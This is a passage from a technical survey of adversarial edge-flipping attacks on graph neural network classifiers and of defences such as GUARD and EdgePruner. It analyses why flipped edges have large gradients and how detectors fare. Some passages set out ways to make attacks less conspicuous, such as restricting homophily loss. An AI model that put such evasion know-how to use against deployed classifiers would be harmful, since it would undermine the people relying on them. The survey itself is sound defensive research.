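| GIN, COLLAB | 80.8% | 73.0% | 54.0% | 57.3% |

The gradient attack clearly won on IMDB-M with the GCN, and GRABNEL clearly won on PROTEINS with the GCN. The other four differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Gradients therefore worked much better here than in Dai and colleagues' test, except against the GCN on PROTEINS, where the gradient attack left accuracy 31 points higher than random search did.

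Wan and colleagues suggest that gradients can fail because so many are hard to estimate accurately, and because a gradient may not predict the effect of a full flip. The first reason is unconvincing for a white-box attack, since backpropagation computes the gradients exactly. The max readout might also have contributed, since the gradient attack did well on PROTEINS against the GIN. But the attack also did well against the max-readout GCN on the other two data sets, and no test varied the readout alone.

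The budget was also large, allowing a number of flips up to 3% of the square of the number of nodes, or about 46 flips for an average PROTEINS graph, which has 73 edges. When Wan and colleagues cut the budget to about five flips, GRABNEL reduced the GCN's accuracy to 26.4%, and with one or two flips it reduced accuracy to 52.6%. They do not report results for the gradient attack at these smaller budgets, where a comparison would be more informative.

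A simpler version of GRABNEL omits the regression, tests random flips one at a time and keeps the best. With the full budget, it lowered the GCN's accuracy on PROTEINS to 10.1%, slightly below GRABNEL's result. On the larger COLLAB graphs, it lowered accuracy only to 49.8%, compared with 35.4% for GRABNEL. Testing random flips can thus be enough on small graphs, but choosing which flips to test helps on larger ones.

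### Altered edges tend to cluster

Wan and colleagues also found that many of the edges GRABNEL flipped shared a node or lay close together. A defender might therefore look for a suspicious region instead of judging each edge separately.

The evidence for clustering comes mainly from looking at examples. In a test on PROTEINS, Wan and colleagues allowed new edges only between nodes at most two steps apart, and the attack succeeded about as often as before. This shows that the attack can succeed by adding edges between nearby nodes, but not that separate flips lie near each other. GRABNEL's search may also encourage clustering, because it generates new candidates by keeping one end of a promising flip and moving the other. However, it does this separately for each flip it commits to.

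Mu and colleagues' attack provides some independent support. It first searches for any set of flips that changes the label. One version divides the graph into clusters of well-connected nodes and tries random flips inside one cluster, then between two clusters, and then across the whole graph. On NCI1, this version found such a set for 88% of graphs, with 13 flips on average. Searching the whole graph from the start succeeded for 59% and needed 43 flips on average. The clustered search needs fewer flips partly because a small cluster has fewer pairs to flip, but its higher success rate suggests that concentrating the flips also helps.

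Other patterns depended on which model was attacked. On IMDB-M, attacks on the GCN tended to merge groups of closely connected nodes, whereas attacks on the GIN tended to make the groups more distinct. A detector built to find one of these changes could therefore miss the other.

### An attacker who sees only the predicted label

Mu and colleagues attack a classifier that returns only a label, without probabilities. The attacker can't measure whether a flip brought the graph closer to being misclassified, so the attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

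The attack assigns each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1 and flips the pair if its number is at least 0.5. It starts with relative weights for the pairs and uses binary search to find how far to scale them up before the label changes. At that scale, the total amount by which the numbers exceed 0.5 is a smooth substitute for the number of flips.

The attack then changes the weights slightly at random and scales the new weights to the same total as the old ones. One query shows whether the new weights change the label. If they do, they need a smaller total to change it than the old weights did, so the attack moves towards them. It averages the answers for 100 random changes before each update. This is a gradient method, but its gradient measures how the size of the attack depends on the weights. It is not the edge gradient g_uv, which need not be large for the flipped edges.

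The next table shows the results against a GIN, with about 1,600 to 1,800 queries per graph. COIL contains graphs made from images of objects, and IMDB is a two-class counterpart of IMDB-M. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from average counts.

| Data | Success rate | Flips per success | Flips that removed an edge | Pairs that are edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 92% | 4.3 | 42% | 25% |
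| IMDB | 82% | 16.2 | 59% | 52% |
| NCI1 | 89% | 7.2 | 8% | 7% |

The attack mostly added edges on NCI1 and mostly removed them on IMDB. This split is close to what flipping random pairs of nodes would give, so it may only reflect how dense the graphs are. Some caution is necessary because the additions and removals that Mu and colleagues report for these data sets add up to more than their reported average number of flips.

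### A detector of attacked graphs

Mu and colleagues also trained graph neural networks to classify whole graphs as attacked or normal. They made training examples by attacking normal graphs and tested the detectors on other graphs that their attack had altered. The detectors do not use edge gradients or identify the altered edges.

A GIN detector trained on examples of the same attack missed 48% of attacked graphs on COIL, 39% on NCI1 and 13% on IMDB. The miss rate fell as the number of flipped edges rose, from the fewest on COIL to the most on IMDB.

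The best detector on NCI1 used a different architecture, Graph U-Net. It missed 25% of attacked graphs and wrongly flagged 20% of normal ones. Half the graphs in the test set were attacked, which is unlikely in practice. If one graph in 100 were attacked, fewer than 4% of this detector's alarms would be correct.

The detectors did much better when they were trained on the same attack they were tested on. When they were trained on graphs altered by PGD instead, they missed about 70% of attacked graphs on NCI1. This suggests that they had learned patterns specific to one attack rather than a general sign of tampering.

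### An attack that uses the gradient of a different loss

Srinivasan and OmKumar (2025), in *An edge sensitivity based gradient attack on graph isomorphic networks*, attack a model that predicts properties of molecules. The model combines a GIN with a second network, which first trains on about 250,000 unlabeled molecules to encode each molecule as node vectors and rebuild its bonds from them. The attack uses the loss from this first training stage.

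1. Encode the molecule and make two noisy copies of its node vectors.
2. Rebuild an adjacency matrix from each of the three sets of vectors.
3. Compute the loss, which is low when the clean vectors reproduce the bonds better than the noisy ones.
4. Differentiate the loss with respect to each rebuilt matrix and add the three gradients.
5. Remove every edge whose total gradient is below the average.

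This gradient does not pass through the readout or the final classifier, so it does not estimate how much an edge affects the prediction. The rule also differs from the flip score, which favours removing edges with strongly negative gradients. An edge can fall below the average and still have a positive gradient.

The attack only removes edges, and no budget limits how many. If the gradients are spread evenly around their average, it deletes about half of the molecule's bonds. Srinivasan and OmKumar apply it at random moments during testing, which amounts to about two thirds of the time if they sample those moments uniformly.

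They measure performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Data | Property | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Blocks replication of the virus | 71.7% | 48.2% |
| ClinTox | Toxicity in clinical trials | 86.9% | 65.9% |
| Tox21 | Twelve measures of toxicity | 80.8% | 58.0% |

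AUC falls by an average of 22 percentage points, or 28% of its original value. Srinivasan and OmKumar give the average drop as 20%, 23% and 25% in different places.

These are large losses, but deleting so many bonds would probably damage any classifier. The experiment did not test deleting the same number of bonds at random, so it does not show that using the gradient to choose them made the attack more effective.

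### An attack without labels

In *A Novel Unsupervised Structural Attack and Defense for Graph Classification*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker has a collection of graphs but no labels and no access to the victim model. They train a GIN as a surrogate, using contrastive learning to make it produce similar vectors for two randomly altered versions of the same graph and different vectors for different graphs.

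The attack then flips single edges and measures the cosine distance between the graph's vector before and after each flip. A small neural network learns to predict this distance from the vectors of the edge's two end nodes. The attack uses this network to score every pair of nodes in a new graph and flips the highest-scoring pairs all at once. It therefore looks for edges where actually flipping them changes the graph's vector most, rather than edges with large gradients.

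On NCI1, no single flip produced a cosine distance above about 0.002, but a few flips had much more effect than the rest. The direction of the change mattered, since six flips against a graph attention network lowered accuracy by 8.28 percentage points when the attack used cosine distance, but by only 2.20 points when it used ordinary distance.

With a budget of three flips, Wang and colleagues report accuracy losses of up to 6.67% for a GCN and 11.67% for a graph attention network. These are the largest losses across six data sets rather than typical ones. They are most likely percentage points. One of the data sets, ENZYMES, has 600 graphs, a tenth of them for testing, and the two figures equal 4 and 7 graphs out of 60. Relative losses would be unlikely to match whole numbers of graphs.

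The label-free attack did more damage than GradArgmax against the graph attention network. Against the GCN, GradArgmax was stronger at low budgets on the three molecule data sets, but the label-free attack overtook it as the budget grew. Wang and colleagues say their version of GradArgmax flips the edge with the largest absolute gradient. If it ignored the gradient's sign, some of its flips would have helped the classifier, which would make the comparison too favourable to the label-free attack.

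### Node results that may not carry over

In attacks on node classifiers, most added edges join nodes from different classes. This pattern has no direct equivalent in attacks on graph classifiers, because the nodes of a molecule or program have no class labels of their own. DICE can't run without those labels, since it chooses edges by class. An attack might still tend to connect nodes with different features, but that would need a separate test.

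Metattack's concentration on labelled nodes doesn't carry over to these attacks either. It arises because some nodes in the attacked graph are used for training, whereas the attacks in this section alter graphs that the classifier has never seen. A defender also can't assume that attackers mostly add edges. Metattack does so on Cora-ML, but Mu and colleagues' attack mostly removed edges on IMDB.

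There is some evidence that attacks still transfer between models. The flips that Wang and colleagues found with a GIN also lowered the accuracy of GCNs and graph attention networks. But a surrogate needs suitable training graphs, and Wan and colleagues point out that an attacker may have none, whereas in node classification the graph under attack also supplies the training data.

The most important gap for a defender is that none of these studies reports how the flipped edges rank by gradient among all the node pairs in the altered graph. With GRABNEL and the hard-label attack, an attacker can do serious damage without computing edge gradients.

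## Why the flipped edges have large gradients

Flipped edges can have large gradients because of selection or structure. A greedy attack selects the pair with the highest flip score, so any pair it flips had a high score at that moment. Structure means that some pairs have large gradients in almost any model trained on the graph, because of their nodes' features, classes and degrees. Selection guarantees a large gradient only in the attacker's surrogate, so a defender who searches for large gradients in their own model can find the flipped edges only if structure also contributes.

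### Selection by the attack

Metattack selects edges this way, as does the CLGA attack in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (2022), which doesn't use labels. CLGA tries to raise a contrastive loss, which is low when a model gives each node similar vectors in two randomly altered copies of the graph and different nodes different vectors. At each step, CLGA considers the node pairs whose gradient sign indicates that a flip would raise the loss, and flips the one with the largest absolute gradient.

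Such attacks choose edges by their gradients, so a large gradient at the moment of the flip is not evidence of anything about the graph. Suppose the flip scores of Cora's 3.7 million node pairs were noise drawn from a normal distribution. The 271 highest-scoring pairs, which an attacker would flip, would still have scores at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average. A defender whose model had different noise would find nothing unusual about those pairs.

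The guarantee also applies only to the gradient of the attacker's loss, computed with the attacker's weights on the partly altered graph just before each flip. Later flips can change that gradient. Nettack and EpoAtk have no such guarantee, although *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) reports that EpoAtk rarely passes over the largest gradient.

### The gradient of a new edge in a one-layer GCN

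A one-layer GCN is simple enough to show which pairs have large gradients for structural reasons. Let e_vc be the evidence that node v carries for class c, which is the entry of XW for that node and class. Without the ReLU, node u's score for class c is

z_uc = Σ_w e_wc / √(d_u d_w),

where w runs over u and its neighbours. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_uc. The loss is the cross-entropy at u, −log p_uy, where y is u's true class. The gradient of adding an edge between u and v then follows in three steps.

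1. Differentiate the loss with respect to u's scores. The result is p_uc for each wrong class and p_uy − 1 for the true class. These numbers are the prediction error at u.
2. Differentiate the scores with respect to a_uv. Increasing a_uv from zero raises z_uc at the rate e_vc / √(d_u d_v).
3. Multiply the two results and add up over the classes.

This gives

g_uv ≈ (Σ_c p_uc e_vc − e_vy) / √(d_u d_v).

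As in any cross-entropy gradient, the numerator contains the error 1 − p_uy as a factor. A new edge therefore has a large positive gradient if the model is unsure or wrong about u, and v carries much more evidence for u's likely wrong classes than for its true class. The gradient is also larger when u and v have low degrees. For a fixed target, the error 1 − p_uy and the degree d_u are the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on v's evidence and degree. If two candidates carry the same evidence, one with a single neighbour has a gradient √(10/2) ≈ 2.2 times as large as one with nine.

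The formula leaves out changes in the degree normalisation, which occur because a new edge raises d_u and d_v. The change in d_v has no effect on u's score while a_uv is zero, because v contributes nothing to it. The change in d_u shrinks all of u's existing terms, but by the same amount whichever node v is, so the ranking of possible additions stays the same. If the model classifies u correctly, shrinking these terms usually raises the loss. Removing an edge has the opposite effect, so the full gradient favours additions over removals slightly more than the formula does.

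### A misprint in a similar formula

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *GUARD*, derive almost the same expression to explain which nodes attackers connect to a target. The one difference is that their Proposition 1 weights v's evidence by the class probabilities of v instead of u. This appears to be a mistake, because the loss depends on the prediction at u, so v's predicted probabilities never enter the derivative. The general gradient formula in their proof uses the probabilities of u, and the proof switches to those of v only in its last lines.

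The mistake doesn't affect the defence based on the proposition. The defence replaces the weighted average of v's evidence with v's largest evidence for any class, which is an upper bound on the average no matter which node's probabilities are used as weights.

The correction does weaken their argument that attackers will choose the same node v for different targets. That argument relies on e_vy being the only term in the printed formula that depends on the target, but with u's probabilities, the other term depends on it too. For example, a node that is ideal for making a theory paper look like a paper on neural networks is useless against a target that really is about neural networks. Under the corrected formula, targets should share their best candidates for v if they have the same true class and lean towards the same wrong one.

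Li and colleagues also say that the result holds for deeper GCNs if one multiplies the weight matrices of all layers together. This multiplication leaves out the extra rounds of averaging. In a two-layer model, v passes on a message that already includes its neighbours' features, so the gradient depends on v's neighbourhood as well as on v.

### How prediction error affects real gradients

In *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Han, Lai and colleagues (2023) provide a partial check on the role of prediction error. They computed the gradients that each node's loss produces in Metattack on the unaltered Cora graph, and plotted their overall size against the node's classification margin. With cross-entropy, misclassified nodes produced large gradients, as expected from the factor 1 − p_uy.

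Nodes with large positive margins also produced sizeable gradients. The one-layer formula does not predict this, because the error of these nodes is close to zero. Metattack's gradient also runs through the training of the weights, which the formula holds fixed. That may explain the difference, but Han and colleagues did not separate the two paths.

The part of the gradient that passes through training is larger for pairs near labelled nodes, which is a separate structural cause of the flipped edges' large gradients. A defender who computes an ordinary gradient with fixed weights won't see this part.

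### Fifty nodes receive most of the attack edges

Li and colleagues first attacked many test nodes in Cora and PubMed with SGA, FGA and IG-FGSM (which averages gradients over values of the edge between 0 and 1). Each attack could flip as many edges as the target had neighbours. They then counted how often the attacks added an edge between a target and each node.

On Cora, the 50 most popular nodes received almost 90% of the attack edges, though they make up only 2% of the nodes in the version used here. On PubMed, the 50 most popular nodes received about 80% and make up 0.25% of the nodes. This concentration fits the corrected formula. Cora has seven classes, so 50 nodes would be enough for a short list of about seven from each class.

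Most of the 500 most popular nodes had at most two neighbours, which is consistent with the factor 1/√d_v. This is stronger evidence on Cora than on PubMed, because only 36% of all nodes on Cora have at most two neighbours, compared with 63% on PubMed.

The defence, GUARD, tries to identify the popular nodes in advance.

1. Train a simple GCN and compute the evidence e_vc of every node for every class.
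2. For each node v, take its largest evidence for any class and subtract its average evidence for the true classes of a sample of labelled nodes. These labelled nodes stand in for possible targets.
3. Divide the result by a power of v's degree.
4. Call the k nodes with the highest scores "anchors".
5. To protect a node, delete any edges between it and the anchors before making a prediction.

GUARD uses the same list of anchors for every target and never computes the gradient of an individual edge. Li and colleagues used 200 anchors on Cora, 500 on PubMed and 20,000 on Reddit. They compared GUARD's list with two simpler lists of the same length, one of random nodes and one of the nodes with the lowest degrees. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on 1,000 targets attacked after training.

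| Graph and attack | No defence | Random anchors | Lowest-degree anchors | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, SGA | 13.8% | 15.3% | 38.7% | 81.7% |
| Cora, FGA | 11.9% | 14.2% | 34.9% | 75.5% |
| Cora, IG-FGSM | 15.2% | 16.1% | 29.5% | 64.8% |
| Cora, Nettack | 7.9% | 10.9% | 22.6% | 56.4% |
| PubMed, SGA | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| PubMed, FGA | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 72.7% |
| Reddit, SGA | 3.1% | 4.2% | 86.5% | 89.8% |

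Without an attack, accuracy on Cora was 82.7% with or without GUARD, and GUARD hardly changed it on the other graphs. The anchors are low-degree nodes, so an unattacked node rarely has an edge to one for GUARD to delete.

The lowest-degree list shows how much degree explains by itself. It worked almost as well as GUARD on Reddit, where only 3% of nodes have two neighbours or fewer, but did not work at all on PubMed, where such nodes are common. On PubMed, v's class evidence must distinguish the nodes that attackers favour from thousands of other low-degree nodes.

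The Nettack result is the best evidence that structure contributes to the large gradients independently of how an attack selects edges, because Nettack never ranks edges by gradient. Deleting edges to nodes for which the formula predicts high gradients restored about two thirds of the accuracy lost to Nettack, so many of Nettack's edges must lead to such nodes. The recovery was larger for FGA (90%) and SGA (99%), which do select edges by gradient.

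The formula explains the role of degree only roughly. Li and colleagues divided by d_v² because that worked best on Cora and Reddit, whereas the derivation gives √d_v. With the square, a node with one neighbour scores 100 times as high as an otherwise identical node with ten. With the square root, it would score about three times as high. The second layer of the GCN may account for part of the gap. In a linear two-layer model, an edge between u and v gives v's own evidence the weight

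(1/√(d_u d_v)) × (1/d_u + 1/d_v),

which falls faster than 1/√d_v as v gains neighbours.

These results apply to attacks on single nodes with a model trained on the original graph. None of the attackers knew which nodes were anchors.

### Why attacks add edges between classes

The one-layer formula also explains why attackers connect nodes from different classes. If v belongs to the same class as u, its evidence e_vy for that class is usually high, so the numerator is negative and adding the edge would lower the loss. If v belongs to a class that the model might confuse with u's, the numerator is usually positive, so adding the edge would raise the loss.

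Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, explain with an even simpler model why adding such an edge tends to beat removing an existing one. Suppose a node takes its label from a vote among its neighbours. It has n₁ neighbours from its own class and n₂ from another, with n₁ > n₂, so the model's confidence in the true class is n₁/(n₁ + n₂). An attacker can give a small weight δ to a new edge to the other class, or take the weight δ away from an existing edge to the node's own class. The confidence becomes

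n₁/(n₁ + n₂ + δ) after the addition,

(n₁ − δ)/(n₁ + n₂ − δ) after the removal.

For small δ, the addition lowers confidence at the rate n₁/(n₁ + n₂)² and the removal at the rate n₂/(n₁ + n₂)², so the addition is n₁/n₂ times as effective. With three neighbours from the node's own class and one from the other, the addition's flip score is three times the removal's. If all the neighbours belong to the node's own class, removing one doesn't change the confidence, because the remaining neighbours all belong to that class too.

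Liu and colleagues generalise from this example to the proposition that the best gradient-based strategy on an idealised graph only adds inter-class edges. The example supports a weaker claim, because it concerns one node and treats all neighbours from a class as equally influential, and because the advantage disappears as n₂ approaches n₁.

They also state that Metattack and GraD use almost their entire budget to add edges between classes. Zügner and Günnemann's own count for Metattack on Cora-ML is lower, with 71% of flips adding an edge between classes and 15% removing an edge within a class.

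Even 71% is hard to interpret without knowing what was available to flip. An attacker who flipped random pairs in a sparse graph would almost always add an edge. Metattack removed about 1% of Cora-ML's existing edges but added fewer than one in 10,000 of the absent ones, so it preferred removals relative to the number of opportunities. The class counts need a similar correction, because with seven classes of equal size, 86% of all pairs would be inter-class, which is close to the 88% of Metattack's added edges that were inter-class. These counts are therefore weak evidence of a structural preference, and the derivations and GUARD's results support one more strongly.

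Liu and colleagues report that their own gradient-based attack, with a 5% budget, lowered homophily (the share of edges that join nodes of the same class) on Cora from 0.744 to 0.702. If every flip had added an inter-class edge, homophily would have dropped to 0.744/1.05 ≈ 0.709, the lowest value possible with this budget. The reported value is slightly lower, so the budget or the edge count must differ from the description. The drop still suggests that nearly all the flips in this attack added inter-class edges.

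They then changed the loss to penalise falls in homophily. At the strictest setting, homophily on Cora fell to 0.727, a drop 40% as large as under the unrestricted attack. The GCN's accuracy was 81.7% without an attack, 68.7% after the unrestricted attack and 72.9% after the restricted one. The restricted attack thus kept about two thirds of the effect while making far fewer conspicuous changes. Adding edges between classes seems to be the easiest way for an attacker to do damage, but not the only way.

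### Dissimilar features without class labels

CLGA has no access to class labels, so it can't use them to connect nodes of different classes. In *EdgePruner*, Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2023) examined the edges CLGA flipped with a 10% budget. On Cora, all 528 flips were additions. The cosine similarity between the features of the two nodes joined by an edge averaged 0.029 for the added edges and 0.167 for the original ones. On Amazon-Computers, a graph of products that customers often buy together, the averages were 0.297 and 0.495.

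The attack thus connects nodes that differ more than ordinary neighbours do. However, two random papers also have few words in common. Kato and colleagues did not measure the similarity of random unconnected pairs, so it is unclear whether CLGA selects for dissimilar nodes or connects them only because most unconnected pairs are dissimilar.

Whether an attack adds more edges than it removes also depends on the training method it targets. The figures above come from attacks on a method called GCA. When CLGA attacked ARIEL, which also trains on adversarially altered copies of the graph, it removed 239 edges from Citeseer and added 216.

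### The same edge before and after the flip

The discussion so far concerns the gradient before a flip, when the attacker chooses an edge. A defender computes the gradient after the flip, and an example shows how much it can change. The example is a two-class model that adds up contributions without dividing by degree. Its score z is positive if it favours the true class, and the probability it gives the true class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

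Node u contributes 1 to its own score, and its two neighbours contribute 1 and 0.5. The score is 2.5, so the true class has a probability of 0.924 and the prediction error is 0.076. An unconnected node would contribute −3, so the gradient for adding an edge to it is 3 × 0.076 = 0.228. Removing the neighbour that contributes 1 has a flip score of only 0.076, so a greedy attacker adds the new edge, which lowers the score to −0.5 and causes the model to misclassify u.

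The gradient of the new edge now depends on the label used in the loss. With the true label, the error has grown to 0.622 and the gradient is 1.87, about eight times as large as before the flip. The model now predicts the other class, and with that predicted label, the error is 0.378 and the gradient is −1.13. The next table continues the example with up to three such edges and gives the gradient of each. In the first row, the edge is still absent.

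| Edges added | Score z | Probability of true class | Gradient, true label | Gradient, predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.924 | +0.228 | +0.228 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.378 | +1.87 | −1.13 |
| 2 | −3.5 | 0.029 | +2.91 | −0.088 |
| 3 | −6.5 | 0.0015 | +3.00 | −0.0045 |

When the gradient is computed with the true label, the attack makes the edges it flips easier to spot because their gradients keep growing. The gradient on an existing edge is positive, so its flip score is negative, as expected after a successful attack.

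When the loss is computed with the predicted label instead of the true one, the gradient of an attack edge has the opposite sign. Removing the edge would now raise the loss, because the edge supports the model's wrong prediction. An edge that the attack didn't add has the same sign if it supports a correct prediction, so a detector can't separate the two by sign alone. The gradient also gets smaller. By the third attack edge, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong class, so small changes to any edge hardly affect the loss.

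The ranking of u's own edges by absolute gradient stays the same throughout. Each gradient is the edge's contribution multiplied by the same error, so the attack edges' gradients remain three times as large as that of the edge worth 1. A defender who examines one node at a time can still find the attack edges, but a single ranking or threshold for the whole graph can miss them. For example, at an untouched node with a score of 0.5, the edge to an ordinary neighbour worth 1 has an absolute gradient of 0.378, about 84 times as large as that of each attack edge at u.

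### Why retraining can shrink the gradients

Training on the altered graph lowers the loss on the labelled nodes, which for cross-entropy means reducing their prediction errors. These errors are a factor in the edge gradients, so the gradients tend to shrink too.

Suppose u is a labelled node with one attack edge. Before retraining, its score is −0.5 and the edge's gradient against the true label is 1.87. Retraining adjusts the weights until the score is 4, although the attack edge still contributes −3. The error falls to 0.018 and the gradient to 0.054. The edge may have distorted the weights in a way that causes errors at other nodes, but the training loss at u no longer reveals the edge.

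This makes poisoning attacks harder to defend against. The defender has the true labels of the training nodes, where Metattack concentrates its flips, but training has already made the errors there small. The errors at other nodes may be large, but the defender has only predicted labels for those nodes, and an error measured against a predicted label looks small when the model is confidently wrong.

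Retraining doesn't always shrink the gradients. A model that stops training early or is strongly regularised may still have large errors on some labelled nodes. Also, training minimises the loss over the weights, not the edges, so it doesn't force any edge gradient to zero.

Kato and colleagues encountered a similar problem with a contrastive loss. They argue that attack edges influence the model during training, which makes its gradients less reliable for choosing which edges to remove. They therefore retrain for only one pass between deletions, since longer training on the altered graph could poison the model.

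### What researchers have measured on altered graphs

The existing evidence is indirect, because none of the studies discussed here compares the gradients of flipped edges with those of untouched edges in an altered graph. A direct test would compute both sets of gradients in a model that the defender could train, and would make the comparison once with true labels and once with predicted labels.

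Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *EGC2*, suggest as an intuition that adversarial changes to a graph "usually have large gradient values" because the attacks use gradients, which is the selection argument again. They study classifiers of whole graphs and measure the centrality of the flipped edges, not their gradients. Two of their findings might seem to link the flipped edges' centrality to their gradients. Centrality measures resembled the absolute gradients of existing edges, with average cosine similarities of 0.65 for degree centrality and 0.68 for closeness centrality. Most of the edges that FGA altered also had high centrality.

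That link is weak. Centralities and absolute gradients are never negative, so their cosine similarity is high even if they are unrelated. Two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The clustering coefficient, another of the measures, was about as similar to the gradients as degree centrality was (0.64), but the altered edges had low values of it, so the same reasoning would predict that their gradients are small.

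EdgePruner, the defence that Kato and colleagues tested against CLGA, provides the closest thing to a direct measurement. Its simplest version uses only gradients.

1. Train the model briefly on the altered graph.
2. Compute the gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to every edge, added up over ten rounds of random changes to the graph.
3. Delete the existing edge with the largest positive gradient, since removing it should lower the loss most.
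4. Repeat until 10% of the edges are gone, then return the version of the graph that had the lowest loss.

This tests whether attack edges still stand out after the flip and after retraining. The loss uses no labels, so there is no need to choose between true and predicted ones.

With GCA as the training method, the gradient-only version found 26% of the adversarial edges on Cora, 18% on Citeseer, 54% on a computer science co-author graph, and 29% on a physics one. Kato and colleagues' caption describes these figures as the share of deleted edges that were adversarial, but they match the share of adversarial edges that the method deleted. On Cora, for example, 26.33% is 139 of the 528 adversarial edges added. Deleting 10% of the edges at random would find about 10% of the adversarial ones, so the gradient-only version did clearly better than chance on these four graphs.

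In the two graphs of Amazon products, the method found 67% of the altered edges among computers but 0.2% among photography products. The 0.2% may be weak evidence about gradients, because the photography graph it returned had lost only 0.02% of its edges.

These results show that some attack edges keep large gradients in a model retrained on the altered graph, but not that the same holds for a classifier's loss. CLGA selected its edges by the gradient of a contrastive loss, and Kato and colleagues searched for them with the same kind of loss. The attack and the defense were matched about as closely as they could be, but the defense still missed about three quarters of the altered edges on Cora.

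## How well an edge's gradient predicts the damage of flipping it

An edge's gradient measures how the loss changes with a tiny change in the edge's weight, while a flip changes the weight by a full unit. The flip score equals the true change in the loss only if the loss changes linearly as a_uv moves between 0 and 1.

### Where the straight line fails

*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network with a single ReLU. Its output rises by 1 when its input goes from 0 to 1, but software computes the derivative at 0 as 0. An edge can therefore have a gradient of zero even though flipping it changes the network's output.

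Degree normalisation makes a model's output nonlinear in an edge's weight even without a ReLU. Suppose a model averages n numbers, one from the target and one from each neighbour, and the average is s. Adding a neighbour that contributes m changes the average by (m − s)/(n + 1), but the gradient estimates (m − s)/n. Removing such a neighbour changes the average by (s − m)/(n − 1), but the gradient estimates (s − m)/n. For a target with four neighbours, the estimate is 20% too large for additions and 20% too small for removals. With 99 neighbours, the error is 1%. An attacker who relies on the gradient will therefore add too many edges at low-degree nodes.

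In this averaging model the estimate at least has the right sign. That isn't guaranteed in a GCN, where each weight depends on the degrees of both nodes. Take a one-layer GCN and a target with no neighbours, whose own evidence for its true class is 1, so its score is 1. Another node has two neighbours and carries evidence of 1.5 for the same class. The derivative of the target's score with respect to an edge between them is

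−1 + 1.5/√3 ≈ −0.13,

so adding the edge looks like a way to hurt the target. After the flip, the score is 1/2 + 1.5/√8 ≈ 1.03, slightly higher than before. The −1 comes from the target's weight on itself, which at first falls fast enough to reach zero by the end of the flip. In fact, it only halves.

*EvA* reports several wrong signs of this kind around each node of Cora-ML, with both cross-entropy and the tanh-margin loss, but it gives only examples and no overall rate. Wrong signs can't dominate on an ordinary GCN, since GradArgmax came within one percentage point of the best possible deletion on three citation graphs.

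### Two flips that cancel

Even if the gradient is exact for each flip, it can be wrong about the pair. Take a linear two-layer GCN without degree normalisation. The target u has one neighbour, j, which carries evidence of 3 for the true class. A third node, k, has no edges and carries −1, and u itself carries nothing. Let a be the weight of a new edge between u and k, and b the weight of a new edge between j and k. The target's score is then

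6 − 2a − b + 3ab.

| Edges added | Score estimated from the original gradients | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| u–k | 4 | 4 |
| j–k | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 3 | 6 |

Adding either edge alone lowers the score and so raises the loss, but adding both has no effect. With both edges in place, j's favourable evidence also reaches u through k, which adds 3 to the score. The gradients on the original graph do not reflect this term, because it is zero while either edge is absent.

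A greedy attack avoids this mistake by recomputing the gradient after each flip. Once it has added u–k, the derivative with respect to b is −1 + 3 = +2, so it does not flip j–k. It can still miss two flips that do harm only together. Suppose k carried no evidence and a distant node had strong evidence for a wrong class. Connecting u to k and k to the distant node would bring that evidence to u, but neither edge would do harm alone, so a greedy attack would have no basis for adding the first one.

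### Adding up gradients along the path

Wu and colleagues try to correct the estimate with integrated gradients, a method that other researchers developed to explain the predictions of image classifiers. It averages the gradient over many points between a starting input and the actual one. For a single edge, this removes the error completely, since

∫₀¹ g_uv(t) dt = L(a_uv = 1) − L(a_uv = 0),

where g_uv(t) is the gradient when the edge has weight t. However, an attacker can get the same number by running the model once with the edge flipped, as Nettack in effect does. Integration saves work only if each backward pass serves many pairs.

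Wu and colleagues describe a path along which all entries of the adjacency matrix change together. The path starts from a graph with no edges to score removals, and from a graph with every pair of nodes joined to score additions. Each edge's score is its share of the total change along the path, which can differ from the effect of flipping that edge alone. One can also read their printed formula as changing one entry at a time, which would be exact but slow.

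They deleted each edge in the neighbourhood of one target in a trained GCN, one at a time, and recorded the change in the probability of the predicted class. Most deletions hardly changed it, yet the plain gradient gave almost every edge some importance. Integrated gradients with 20 steps looked much closer to the measured effects. The comparison is only visual and covers a single target, with no correlation reported, but it suggests that deleting many edges with a noticeable gradient has little effect.

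The better estimates made little difference to attacks. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of an attack that ranks changes by the derivative of the predicted class's probability. With plain gradients, the retrained GCN classified 4% of targets correctly on Cora-ML, 6% on Citeseer and 4% on Pol.Blogs, compared with 0%, 1% and 1% with integrated gradients. In the GUARD tests on Cora, an attack with integrated gradients was slightly weaker than FGA.

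### The same edge in 500 surrogates

The gradients an attacker gets from a surrogate also depend partly on chance. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* describes retraining a surrogate 500 times from different random weights and recording the gradients of two edges. One edge's gradient averaged about 0.004 and the other's about 0.007, and attacking the second edge did more damage. But the two ranges overlapped, so a single surrogate could rank the edges in the wrong order. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 to the node features also made the gradients fluctuate.

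Their attack, AtkSE, adds three corrections to the usual poisoning loop.

- It computes the gradient on five copies of the graph with slightly noisy features and takes the average.
- It adds 0.8 times the running total from earlier flips. After many flips, the newest gradient makes up about a fifth of the total weight, so the attack averages over several surrogates without training extra ones.
- It keeps the 64 pairs with the best scores, computes their gradients at edge weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and flips the pair with the best average.

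The last correction only reorders pairs that already rank highly by plain gradient, so it misses damaging edges whose plain gradient is tiny or has the wrong sign.

The table shows the accuracy of a GCN after poisoning with a 5% budget, including versions of AtkSE that lack one correction.

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
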